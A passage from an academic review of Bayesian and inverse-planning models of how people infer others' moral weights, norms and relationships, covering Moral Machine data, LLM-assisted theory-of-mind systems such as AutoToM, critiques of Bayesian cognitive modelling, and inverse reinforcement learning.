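The largest set of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and somebody dies either way. There are twenty kinds of possible victim, including a girl, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing on a green or a red light. Each session has 13 dilemmas. By October 2017, over 3 million people in more than 180 countries had given over 30 million answers.

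Kim and colleagues used these answers to infer each respondent's moral weights. They first broke the characters down into 18 abstract features, so that the female doctor counts as female and as a doctor, and an elderly man counts as old. The utility of an outcome adds up the features of everybody it saves:

U(outcome) = the sum, over the features, of (w × number of characters saved who have that feature)

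P(swerve) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(U(swerve) − U(stay))))

The second line is the softmax rule for two options with β = 1.

Suppose a respondent has a weight of 0.8 on youth, 0.5 on doctors and −0.6 on crossing against a red light. Swerving would save a girl who is crossing on red, and staying would save a female doctor who is crossing on green. Both are female, so that feature cancels out. Swerving is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and staying is worth 0.5, so the probability of swerving is 0.43. If the weight on youth were 1.8, the probability would be 0.67. An analyst who learns the weight on youth from choices about girls can also use it to predict choices about boys.

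A session's 13 yes-or-no answers are too few to determine 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical model, like the one for the simulated villagers. They also use the model to estimate how the weights correlate across respondents. For example, if weights on infants and on pregnant women vary equally and correlate at 0.8, a respondent whose weight on infants is 1 above average probably has a weight on pregnant women about 0.8 above average, even if none of the respondent's dilemmas included a pregnant woman.

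To test the model, the researchers took 10,000 respondents with 13 answers each, or 130,000 decisions. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- One gave each of the characters its own weight and used the same weights for every respondent.
- Another also used the same weights for everybody, but put them on the abstract features.
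- The last gave every respondent separate weights on the features, with no group to learn from.

The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew. The model with separate weights did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to predict another's. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over the separate-weights model to its use of the group average, and its advantage over the shared-weights model to its allowance for individual differences. The test treated everyone in a sample as one group, so it does not show whether the hierarchical model can distinguish one culture's values from another's.

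The inferred weights also predicted how long people took to answer. The 1,727 respondents in the United States answered faster when the model predicted their choice with more certainty. Kim and colleagues suggest that an observer could therefore take a quick decision as a sign that the person valued one option much more than the other.

In this work, the analyst infers people's weights from their answers, and no participant watched anyone else choose or said what the choice revealed. Accurate predictions therefore show that a program can recover these weights, but not that people infer one another's values in the same way. The researchers still supplied the options and decided which features could matter, though they mention learning the features from data as a possible extension.

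### What a sum of weights misses

In a much larger analysis, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) tested whether such sums describe people's choices well. They used 15.2 million answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and compared several models of choice with a neural network that had over 3,000 parameters and no built-in theory of morality.

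| Model | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 0.630 |
| A value for each character, added up | 0.719 |
| Values and penalties together | 0.756 |
| The same, with added principles and interactions | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Most common answer to each exact dilemma | 0.804 |

A simple sum with 22 parameters comes within about one percentage point of the network. The bottom row shows the highest score possible for a model that predicts the same answer from everyone. This figure is slightly too high because the same answers were used both to choose the predictions and to score them. Much of the remaining error therefore reflects disagreement between respondents. A model with separate weights for each person, like that of Kim and colleagues, could in principle score higher.

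Although the sum was accurate overall, it was wrong by 35 to 44 percentage points about how many people would choose each side in the five dilemmas where it differed most from the network. In all five, the car had to swerve to save a human who was crossing illegally instead of an animal that was crossing legally. Most people swerved, but the sum often predicted the opposite because the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues corrected this by adding a principle that humans come before animals, regardless of the signal or the car's direction.

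They found such errors by comparing the sum with the network instead of with the raw answers, because the largest gaps between the sum and the raw answers are often noise. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas the share was between 11 and 26 per cent. The first figure was probably noise, and a researcher who trusted it would have invented a principle to explain it.

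The comparison also suggested three patterns that a simple sum misses, and Agrawal and colleagues confirmed them, with one or two exceptions, in new preregistered experiments:

- Criminals seem to lose some of the protection that humans have over animals. People saved a criminal instead of a dog 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved other men.
- People largely excuse children who cross illegally on their own, but not children who cross with an adult.
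- When there is no signal and the car is heading for a man rather than a woman, or for a large person rather than an athlete, people treat the one in its path almost as if he were crossing illegally. They give women and athletes more benefit of the doubt.

The second pattern is the most relevant to inverse planning. Agrawal and colleagues compare it to the legal idea that children often do not know they are doing wrong. If this is right, respondents were inferring what the pedestrians knew as well as adding up their features. A fixed weight on crossing against the light cannot capture that inference. Kim and colleagues' model counts every pedestrian who crosses on red, so an adult joining the child would increase the penalty by the same amount as another child would.

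There is also a question about what the weights mean. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that the inferred utilities measure only what individuals prefer, which is not the value that utilitarian philosophers want to maximize. Even a precise weight on athletes would not reveal whether a respondent believes that athletes deserve to be saved first or simply finds it easier to picture them with a future. (Whether a machine should act on such weights is a further question.)

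### Letting a language model supply the options

In everyday life, nobody provides a list of 18 features. Chen and colleagues, whose model of shared food and intimacy appeared earlier, therefore use a language model to supply the options and their features, and a Bayesian model to draw the inference.

The researchers give the language model, Llama 3.3 70B, a short story, the actions of the two people in it, and the question the observer has to answer. The model then generates alternatives, usually two to four, that the pair could realistically have chosen. In a separate step, it scores every action from 0 to 6 on how fully it achieves the pair's goal, how much effort it takes, and how much it exposes the two people to each other. It scores this exposure, the risk, regardless of how close they are. The researchers repeat the procedure 20 times for each version of a story to allow for variation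 in the model's answers.

The scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, go into the utility of each action:

U = w_v × desire × goal achieved − w_e × effort − w_d × risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

The last two terms are the costs described earlier, effort and discomfort. The three weights set how much each term counts. The Bayesian model applies the softmax rule to the list of actions and infers whatever the story leaves out.

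In one of the stories, Carissa and Josh are at a basketball game and have only enough cash for one hot dog. They can go without it, cut it in half with a knife, or take turns biting it. Suppose w_v = 4, w_e = 3, w_d = 3 and γ = 1. Both ways of sharing fully achieve the goal. Biting takes no effort but has a risk of 1. Cutting has no risk but takes an effort of 0.2 if there are knives beside the stand, or 0.9 if the nearest ones are across the arena. An observer at first thinks the pair are equally likely to be close (intimacy 0.9) or formal (0.1), then sees them take turns biting.

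| Desire for the hot dog | Knives | P(biting) if close | P(biting) if formal | Belief that they are close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.9) | Nearby | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Strong (0.9) | Far away | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Weak (0.2) | Nearby | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Weak (0.2) | Far away | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

Biting is weakest as evidence of closeness when the two are hungry and knives are far away. The result also depends on the language model's list. If the list had not included the knife in the first row, the observer's belief would have risen only to 0.58.

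### Six experiments and two reduced models

Chen and colleagues gave adults in the United States 16 stories in each of six experiments. Participants rated the pair's desire, their closeness or the effort of the safer option, both before and after learning what the pair did. Four experiments used stories about food, and the other two used different kinds of exposure, such as borrowing a chapstick, sharing a sleeping bag or comparing salaries.

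The table gives the full model's correlation with the average change in people's ratings, and its gain in log-likelihood per participant over the two reduced models: an ordinary inverse planning model without discomfort, and a model with discomfort alone. A gain of 0.08 means the full model makes a typical participant's answers 1.08 times as probable, and a gain of 4.48 makes them 88 times as probable.

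| Stories | What participants infer | Participants | Correlation | Gain over model without discomfort | Gain over discomfort alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Desire | 481 | 0.992 | 0.08 | 3.30 |
| Food | Desire and effort | 237 | 0.993 | 0.34 | 5.74 |
| Food | Relationship | 239 | 0.992 | 4.48 | 0.08 |
| Food | Relationship and effort | 120 | 0.988 | 2.57 | 3.11 |
| Other | Desire and effort | 239 | 0.990 | 0.15 | 4.30 |
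| Other | Relationship and effort | 238 | 0.982 | 2.21 | 1.77 |

The large gains are unsurprising, because a model that omits relationships or desire cannot be used to infer whichever one it omits. The small gains are more informative, because in those comparisons the reduced model could produce predictions for the whole task. When participants inferred desire, the ordinary model did nearly as well by this measure, even though people's judgments changed with the relationship and its predictions barely did. People took sharing as stronger evidence of hunger when the two people sharing had a formal relationship, since only a strong desire would make up for the awkwardness.

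The researchers also departed from their plan in ways that favor the full model. They had intended to compare the models mainly by likelihood, but made correlation the main measure. After examining the errors, they added a rule that gives some alternatives extra weight when an action is surprising. Under the original plan, the full model and the ordinary one tied in the two experiments where participants inferred desire and effort together. The evidence for including discomfort in the model is therefore strong when people infer relationships, but when they infer desire it comes mostly from the pattern of average judgments.

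The correlations are also based on average answers, and the differences between versions of the stories account for only 24 to 50 per cent of the variation in individual answers. However, the weights that Chen and colleagues fitted to the food stories predicted judgments of the other stories with a correlation of 0.977, so the model is not limited to the food stories.

All three models used the same alternatives and scores, so the comparison tests the Bayesian part and not the language model's contribution. The researchers did not check whether participants thought of the same alternatives. They instructed the language model to answer like an ordinary American adult, so its risk scores would probably be wrong in a country where colleagues routinely eat from one dish.

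### Building the Bayesian model automatically

Chen and colleagues still wrote the utility function themselves, and it applies only to stories about closeness and exposure. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to build the remaining parts of the model as well. Their system answers questions that require theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe and want from how they behave.

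One of its test stories is about Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts making a bouquet. Does she believe the roses are fresh? AutoToM begins with the smallest model that could answer, containing the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes. The language model proposes possible values for each and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and the system applies Bayes' rule. The first model gives each answer a probability of 0.50, so the system has to decide whether to expand it. It scores a model by

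score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × number of mental variables

where uncertainty is the entropy, which is 0.693 for two equally likely answers, and α is a small charge for complexity. Here the score is −0.733, below the required −0.693. The system therefore adds Kavya's goal and her action, since somebody who wants a beautiful bouquet would hardly use roses she thought were damaged. If this were not enough, it could bring in earlier events.

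The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five sets of test questions. AutoToM used GPT-4o as its language model, and the researchers also tested GPT-4o alone. The last column shows results for Bayesian models that they specified by hand.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | Models specified by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM (open-ended stories) | 82.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| ToMi (short stories about beliefs) | 77.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
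| MuMA-ToM (several agents, video and text) | 63.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 50.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| MMToM-QA (long episodes, video and text) | 44.0 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
| Average | 63.4 | 80.9 | 82.7 |

Automatically constructed models score less than two points lower on average than models specified by hand. The Bayesian part helps most with long episodes and nested beliefs. On open-ended stories, which most resemble those of Chen and colleagues, it adds only 4.5 points. In the final version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperforms large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

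Newer systems have overtaken AutoToM on some tests. On a leaderboard from April 2026, Wizwand's *Theory of Mind Question Answering on MMToM-QA*, a system called PDDL-MIND scores 88.3, compared with 83 for AutoToM and 82.5 for humans. For the test with several agents, Wizwand's *Theory of Mind Question Answering on MuMa-ToM* lists PDDL-MIND at 88.8 and humans at 93.5. Language models have also improved without any Bayesian part. A forum post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, uses a measure that requires a correct answer to every version of a question. GPT-4 scored 12.3 on it in 2023. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and two other recent models all scored above 60, compared with 87.5 for humans, and stronger models have come out since. AutoToM's lead over GPT-4o may therefore be a poor guide to how much a Bayesian part would add to the best current models.

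In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates hypotheses about an agent's preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. The system then uses Bayes' rule to update the hypotheses' probabilities after every action. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that learns to infer beliefs without examples labelled with the correct belief. The model often matches or beats AutoToM at predicting actions, but is not always the best at identifying beliefs.

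In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer beliefs and desires from the paths of simulated pedestrians. A user can change an inferred belief, for instance so that the pedestrian thinks a café is closed, and see how the predicted destination changes. The researchers treat the performance of ordinary inverse planning as roughly the best possible here, because the simulated pedestrians move almost exactly as it assumes. Training the network also required the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires, which nobody has for real people.

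### What a moral version would need

These systems infer beliefs, goals, preferences or relationships, but not moral principles, and nobody appears to have built a hybrid that infers principles from actions in this way. Chen and colleagues distinguish intimacy from concern for another's welfare, since coworkers can care about each other's success and still stay formal with each other. Conversely, someone might share a hot dog with a close friend and cheat that friend the next day.

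Suppose a cashier gives Lena $20 too much in change, and she hands it back. A language model could generate alternative actions, such as keeping the money or putting it in a charity box. It could then score each action on Lena's gain, the cashier's loss, the effort and whether the action breaks a norm. The utility would need a moral weight on the cashier and a penalty for breaking the norm, in place of the discomfort term. Even then, her honesty could come from concern for the cashier, a rule against keeping other people's money, or a wish to look honest to a friend beside her. Telling these motives apart would require data on what she does when the loss falls on a large company, or when she is alone.

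It would also have to treat people as separate agents. Chen and colleagues model each pair as a single planner with shared desires, which works for two friends with one hot dog but cannot represent a person who gives in to pressure or takes advantage of someone else. Several earlier models, such as the one with Small and Large in the maze, already model each agent separately.

The scoring is harder to get right. A language model can estimate the cashier's loss in dollars without judging whether keeping the money is wrong. But when it scores the harm of an insult or a broken promise, the score may include a moral opinion, which the Bayesian part would then attribute to Lena. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking the model for concrete consequences and checking its scores against scores from people in Lena's community.

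AutoToM's method of choosing a model would cause a different problem because its score rewards certainty, whereas an observer who has seen only one honest act should remain uncertain about the motive. Zhang and colleagues also found that the language model's probability estimates are sometimes wrong when several hypotheses are similar, as altruism and guilt are in the dictator game. Each question in AutoToM's tests has one correct answer that the story makes clear. A test of moral inference would need a different standard, such as people's ratings of an agent's principles before and after each action, or the agent's own later choices.

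## What the models share and how well human judgments support them

Researchers have tested many, but not all, of these models against people's ratings or predictions. The table compares the main cases involving moral judgment.

| Case | Inferred | Fixed in advance | Human data | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents in a maze (Ullman and colleagues) | Both agents' goals, including helping and hindering | Possible goals, cost of each move | Adults' judgments | Ten visual cues |
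| Lion and elephants (Hamlin and colleagues) | Whether an elephant is helpful | Possible characters, what each elephant saw | Infants' choices | Models that ignore what the elephants know |
| Trolley cases (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues) | The agent's wishes, norm and intention | The diagram of the decision | Adults' judgments | A version with fewer parameters |
| Simulated village (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues) | Weights on principles, personal ties | Six principles, all payoffs | None | None for the inference |
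| Moral Machine (Kim and colleagues) | Weights on 18 features | The features and both options | People's own choices, no observers | Models without individual differences or a group average |
| Dictator game (Stanley and colleagues) | Self-interest and altruism | The two motives, all payoffs | Students' predictions | Fixed types of people, models without learning |
| *Golden Balls* (Houlihan and colleagues) | Concern for money, fairness and reputation | Payoffs, priors taken from ratings | Adults' judgments | Models without social motives or without inference |
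| Trays and litter (Tan and Ong) | Whether a norm exists | Probabilities estimated by other participants | Adults' judgments | Models without norms or without desires |
| Apples and a river (Oldenburg and Tan) | Which of 68 norms apply | The list of norms, the planner | None | Learning habits from reward |
| Punishment (Radkani and colleagues) | Wrongness of the act, three traits of the authority | Effects of each penalty | Adults' judgments | Linear regressions |
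| Shared food (Chen and colleagues) | Desire, effort and closeness | The utility function, options and scores from a language model | Adults' judgments | Models without discomfort, or with discomfort alone |

### The same inference with different contents

Every model in the table has a set of possible motives or rules, a prior over them, and a way to calculate how probable each one makes the observed behavior. Most calculate this probability from utilities with the softmax rule. The trolley model instead keeps only the motives under which the act was the best choice, and Tan and Ong took the probabilities from participants' estimates. Recent work still uses the softmax rule. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for instance, applies it to the estimated cost of completing a plan, and infers an agent's goals and beliefs together.

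The models differ more in what the agent cares about. A large enough benefit outweighs any moral weight or any finite penalty for breaking a norm. For example, if the penalty for eating the last apple is 4, someone who values the apple at 2 takes it with a probability of 0.12, while someone who values it at 8 takes it with a probability of 0.98. Under an absolute rule, neither would take it. An observer therefore needs to watch people with a lot to gain before concluding that a rule is absolute. Obligations in Oldenburg and Tan's model are closer to absolute rules, since an agent stops collecting apples until it has dealt with its obligations.

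An observer can also combine evidence about a norm from everyone in the group. But one person's behavior is evidence about another's moral weights only if the observer assumes that the two people are alike, as the hierarchical models do.

The models also differ in how they treat time. In the dictator game, each choice is complete in itself, so a Bayesian observer reaches the same conclusion whatever order the choices come in. Steps in a maze are parts of a plan, so a late step can change how an observer interprets all the earlier ones. In *Theory of Minds* (2019), participants watched hunters who could corner a stag together or catch a hare alone. Two hunters seemed to be closing in on the stag until one turned aside for a hare. That move reversed both the participants' and the model's judgments about who was cooperating.

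### What a high correlation shows

A correlation near 1 means that people's average ratings rise and fall with the model's output across situations. This is good evidence that people respond to the factors in the model, such as a helper's sacrifice or an authority's bias. But the ratings can still differ from the model's numbers. If a model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for three situations and people's averages are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, the correlation is 1, even though people barely distinguish the situations.

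A model can also match the average human judgment without matching any individual's. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 that an agent is kind. The average rating will be 0.70 if everyone gives that answer, but also if 70 per cent of people are certain the agent is kind and the rest are certain the agent is not.

Averaging also removes noise. If each person's ratings correlate with the model at r, and people depart from the model independently of one another, the average rating of n people correlates with the model at

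r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²) ÷ n)

With r = 0.50 and 50 people, the model's correlation with the average ratings is 0.97. A model can therefore explain only a quarter of the variation in each person's ratings and still match the averages almost perfectly. The results for shared food follow this pattern.

The size of a correlation also depends on what the researchers choose to correlate. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, discuss an experiment in which people learned the line number of a friend's favorite line and estimated the poem's length. If the favorite is line 32, the poem must have at least 32 lines, so the question already gives part of the answer. When Marcus and Davis plotted only the number of remaining lines, the model's fit was visibly worse. For the same reason, the correlations for changes in belief after a punishment are more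 informative than the higher correlations for final beliefs.

Even a model that matched every individual's judgments would not show what mental process produced them. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, compare Bayesian models to the aerodynamics of bird flight, which explains what a wing has to achieve but not how muscle and bone achieve it. They point out that exact Bayesian calculation would be impossibly slow for most realistic problems, so people must be using some approximation. For example, people could store memories of past events and recall the ones most like the present case. Common events would leave more memories, so the number of memories would serve as a prior, and their similarity to the present case would serve as a likelihood. Someone who receives a favor that required sacrifice might remember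 how other people who did such favors behaved later.

Levy (2023) argues in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* that this reliance on approximation prevents the models from showing that people are rational by Bayes' standard. In *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*, Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2017) propose setting optimality aside and using Bayesian models to describe how people think. The models of moral inference would mostly keep their value under this proposal, because their most useful claims are about which motives people consider and how those motives interact.

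### Why the choice of rival matters

Fitting human judgments better than a rival model is weak evidence for a model if the rival was unlikely to fit well. Several rivals in the table are the main model with parts removed, and others lack a variable that people would obviously use. When such a rival fits poorly, the result shows that the missing part matters, but people might take that part into account without inverse planning.

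Bowers and Davis made a broader form of this complaint in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argued that researchers seldom compare Bayesian models with theories in which people use good but imperfect shortcuts. People should do fairly well under either kind of theory, so the two will often make similar predictions.

The first example of helping illustrates the problem. An observer's belief that the agent cared was 0.53 after help that brought the agent a gain of 2, 0.88 after help that brought a loss of 2, and 0.97 after help that brought a loss of 4. Someone who ignored Bayes' rule and rated care by the size of the sacrifice would give ratings that correlate with these beliefs at 0.99.

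To separate the two, an experiment needs a case in which they disagree. Suppose the agent would have lost the 4 even without helping. The sacrifice looks just as large, but an agent who does not care would now help half the time, so the model's probability that the agent cares falls from 0.97 to 0.66. The best comparisons in this field have this structure. In Baker and colleagues' study, an agent walked around a wall that had a gap in it. In Hamlin and colleagues' study, elephants opened the same doors whether or not they had seen what the lion liked. In both studies, the visible movement stayed the same or nearly the same while the best explanation for it changed.

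### Could a Bayesian model fit any result?

Bowers and Davis also argue that modelers can choose the prior, the likelihood and the utility after seeing the data, and can therefore make almost any behavior look rational. Suppose participants see an agent give up 2 so that another person gains 4, and their average estimate of the probability that the agent cares about that person is 0.60. A modeler could match that estimate by setting the prior to 0.17. If the estimate had been 0.95, the modeler could have matched it with a prior of 0.72.

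The list of possible motives gives the modeler even more freedom. Suppose the agent again gives up 2, but the other person gains only 1. If the possible moral weights are 0 and 1, each equally likely at the start, the observer's average estimate of the weight is 0.69, compared with 0.88 when the other person gains 4, so the agent looks more caring when the benefit is larger. Adding a possible weight of 3 and making all three equally likely reverses the order, with estimates of 2.20 for the smaller benefit and 1.94 for the larger one. A modeler who already knew how participants had answered could pick whichever list matched their answers.

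*Theory of Minds* reports that people's judgments differed from the model's in a few scenarios, and that in one of these a stronger prior on cooperation brought the model's inferences closer to people's. People may well expect cooperation, but the adjustment doesn't test whether they do, because it was made after their answers were known.

Marcus and Davis add that researchers may report the tasks on which people look rational and leave out similar tasks on which they don't. For example, one model of intuitive physics predicted people's judgments about towers of blocks very well. When Marcus and Davis applied it to balance beams, which obey the same principles, it predicted that people would always answer correctly. But children and many adults make systematic mistakes, such as counting the weights but ignoring their distance from the center.

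They also criticized the choice rule in a model of how listeners interpret words. Suppose a speaker wants to identify an object that is both blue and a circle. "Circle" describes only that object, but "blue" also describes another. A speaker following a rule like softmax says "circle" two thirds of the time, while one following the standard rule of decision theory always does. A model with the standard rule fitted listeners' answers much worse than one with the softmax-like rule.

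Frank (2014), who helped create the model, replied in a blog post, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)*, that none of its parameters were fitted to the data. Frank and colleagues had already used the same choice rule in 2009, and at least two groups had repeated the experiment with very similar results. Frank accepted that one task was too few and that the model needed wider testing. Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) defended the consistency of this line of work in *Relevant and Robust*. In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis conceded that point but noted that Bayesian models of other tasks use different choice rules, with no principle for deciding which applies. They also re-examined a model of an experiment with squeaky toys. The model assumes that infants choose among four hypotheses, but Marcus and Davis counted 43 about equally plausible hypotheses, and more than 7,500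 models that a theorist could have justified equally well.

Griffiths and colleagues gave a more general defense. They distinguished the Bayesian framework, which no single result could refute, from particular models, which can fail. They argued that neural networks and other rival approaches have just as many adjustable parts, and that a Bayesian modeler at least has to state the prior and the utility openly. They also denied that the usual aim is to prove people optimal, and doubted that there are any "Bayesian fundamentalists" of the kind Jones and Love (2011) criticized. Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that, in practice, researchers do treat a successful model as evidence that people are close to optimal.

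Griffiths and colleagues are right that a particular model can fail, but only if something limits the modeler's choices before the data are collected. If the modeler in the example above keeps the prior of 0.17, the two possible weights and β = 1, the model predicts a belief of 0.85 after help that costs the agent 4, and 0.19 after help that gains the agent 2. Participants' judgments could easily differ from either prediction. The criticism therefore has to be assessed separately for each model.

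### Predictions with fixed parameters

Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, observed that researchers had often tuned inverse planning models to maximize their correlation with people's ratings, without exploring how the same settings would perform when the situation changed. Two of the moral and social models have since passed a test of this kind. Radkani and colleagues kept the constants of the punishment model fixed for two new studies. Chen and colleagues similarly reused their weights from stories about food, although a language model supplied new scores for each new story.

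The criticism applies only partly to some other studies. Jern and colleagues fitted no parameters to people's rankings of candies and shocks, but those choices involved no moral motives. In Tan and Ong's experiment, other participants supplied the prior, so it could not be adjusted to suit the answers, but this also meant that the experiment did not test planning. Houlihan and colleagues tested their formula for emotions on new observers, though with priors based on people's ratings.

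Overfitting is a greater risk for the trolley model, which had up to five adjustable parameters and only 11 versions of one dilemma to match. It is also a greater risk for the dictator game model, which had a separately fitted prior for each student. The simulated village has no human data to fit, so it can't be overfitted to them, but it also has no support from them as a description of observers.

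### Observers who expect mistakes

Softmax allows for small, random errors in how agents act, but people also forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and misremember what they were trying to do. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether observers allow for these limitations. In its model, the agent searches a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, then plans again. It may also confuse its goal with a similar one or perform an action it didn't intend.

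In the first experiment, an agent in a maze wanted one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. The researchers showed 16 animations to people in the United States and analyzed answers from 18 of them. In one animation, the agent used its only key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem and then got stuck at the second. People recognized that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The ordinary softmax model instead assigned more probability to the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without another key. Across all the animations, the model that allows for the agent's mistakes had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average judgments.

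In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", the 27 people in the analysis understood that it meant "pear", whereas the softmax model rated "reap" as more likely because it took fewer moves to reach from there. The model that allows for mistakes had a correlation of 0.86 with people's judgments. Simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake, including unintended actions in the maze. The researchers chose each model's parameters separately for each experiment to maximize its correlation, so they did not test fixed settings in a new task. However, the full model kept its overall advantage under most of the settings they tried.

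A model with only softmax noise will therefore produce overly harsh judgments of well-meaning but careless people. In the example where the agent loses 2 by helping and the other person gains 4, the observer's belief that the agent cares falls from 0.50 to 0.12 if no help arrives. If one in five attempts to help fails through poor planning, and the observer cannot see the attempt, the belief should fall only to 0.25. An observer who sees the failed attempt would have more reason to think the agent cares.

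Alanqary and colleagues gave the agent limited foresight, but observers have limits too. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, propose that when a goal can be reached in many ways, observers consider mainly the plans that are easy to predict. Full inverse planning adds up all the plans that could achieve a goal:

P(path | goal) ∝ the sum, over plans, of P(path | plan) × P(plan | goal)

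An alternative model replaces P(path | plan) with P(plan | path), which measures how readily the path so far suggests each plan. This favors plans that the agent could finish with little further travel, even if a better route existed from the start.

Forty-seven adults in Japan viewed nine displays of an agent collecting colored parts to make a product. Several identical parts lay around the grid, so the agent could make the same product in different ways. Participants saw part of the agent's path and rated four possible products. Average ratings correlated at 0.916 with the model that favors predictable plans and at 0.765 with full inverse planning. The full model also did worse when the agent had more types of part left to collect, but the other model did not.

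The displays were designed to make the two models' predictions differ, so the gap may be smaller in everyday situations. But the individual results suggest that the bias is real. Full inverse planning correlated with individual participants' ratings at only 0.513 on average. If participants had departed from the model independently, averaging the ratings of all 47 should have raised the correlation to about 0.97. It rose only to 0.765, which means that many participants must have departed from the model in the same direction. Full inverse planning still described a few participants better than Nakahashi and Yamada's model did. When Nakahashi and Yamada adjusted the strength of the bias for each person, their model's average correlation with individual ratings was 0.738.

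### Cheaper ways to infer motives

Observers might save effort by starting with a simple model of the agent and replacing it only when it fails. Pöppel and Kopp built a program that first assumes an agent has all the information the program has. If the agent's moves become too surprising, the program switches to a model in which the agent is unsure about the maze or the exits. They tested it on 687 routes that people with different amounts of information had taken through mazes. On average, the program predicted people's moves better than a full Bayesian model that considered every possibility at once, and it ran about 13 times as fast. When people did not know which exit was which, the two predicted about equally well.

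This experiment showed that the shortcut predicts what walkers did, but it did not test whether human observers use the shortcut to interpret them. If people do use it, they should make the characteristic moral mistake of at first blaming someone for harm that the person could not have foreseen, and reconsidering only if something else about the behavior seems odd.

A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses another way to reduce mental effort, the "factive" theory of mind that some primates seem to have. It keeps track of what others know without simulating what they falsely believe. That would be enough for the lion experiment, where infants only had to distinguish elephants that knew the lion's preference from elephants that did not. The paper also argues that because simulating other minds takes effort, people consider only goals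 they already know about. If so, an observer may fail to understand an unfamiliar moral principle because they never consider it as an explanation.

The principles that come to an observer's mind probably depend on where the observer grew up, but none of the experiments in the table compares observers from different societies. The Moral Machine covers more than 180 countries but did not ask participants to infer other people's principles. Nakahashi and Yamada tested people in Japan, and Alanqary and colleagues tested people in the United States, but they used different tasks, so comparing their results cannot reveal a cultural difference.

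A good comparison would show observers in several societies the same acts, such as an official hiring a nephew. Researchers would first measure what people in each place expect of officials and how bad they think the consequences of refusing a relative would be for the official. They would then put those answers into the model and change nothing else. If the model predicted judgments equally well everywhere, different expectations alone could explain cultural differences in moral inference. If it failed in some places, people there might be using a different theory of why others act.

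## Could a machine infer ethical motivation in this way?

Any observer, human or artificial, needs some theory of why people act before it can infer a motive. A machine could use the theories described so far. In outline, the proposal has four parts:

1. The data are a record of a person's choices. For each choice, the record includes the other options, what each would have done to everybody affected, what the person knew, and who was watching.
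2. The hypotheses are combinations of motives, such as moral weights on other people, penalties for breaking norms and a concern for reputation. Each combination has a prior.
3. The output is a posterior over these combinations, calculated by Bayes' rule from a model of how people choose.
4. The machine uses the posterior to predict what the person will do and to decide how to act itself. When its decision depends on motives it cannot yet tell apart, it asks or waits for more evidence.

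The first three parts don't determine what the machine should do with its conclusions. It might serve the person's values, adopt them, or only take them into account.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers have worked on a very similar problem since 2000, when Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to find a reward function that would explain observed behavior.

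Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, in which Google Maps inferred from 110 million trips what travellers care about in a route, such as traffic, distance and scenery. Its recommendations improved by 16 to 24 per cent on a measure of route quality.

The Bayesian form comes from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The method puts a prior on reward functions and uses the softmax rule for the likelihood, giving a probability for each possible reward instead of a single best guess. The calculation is the same as in inverse planning, with "reward" in place of "motive". The main difference is that cognitive scientists judge success by comparing the posterior with human judgments, whereas engineers usually want a machine that behaves well.

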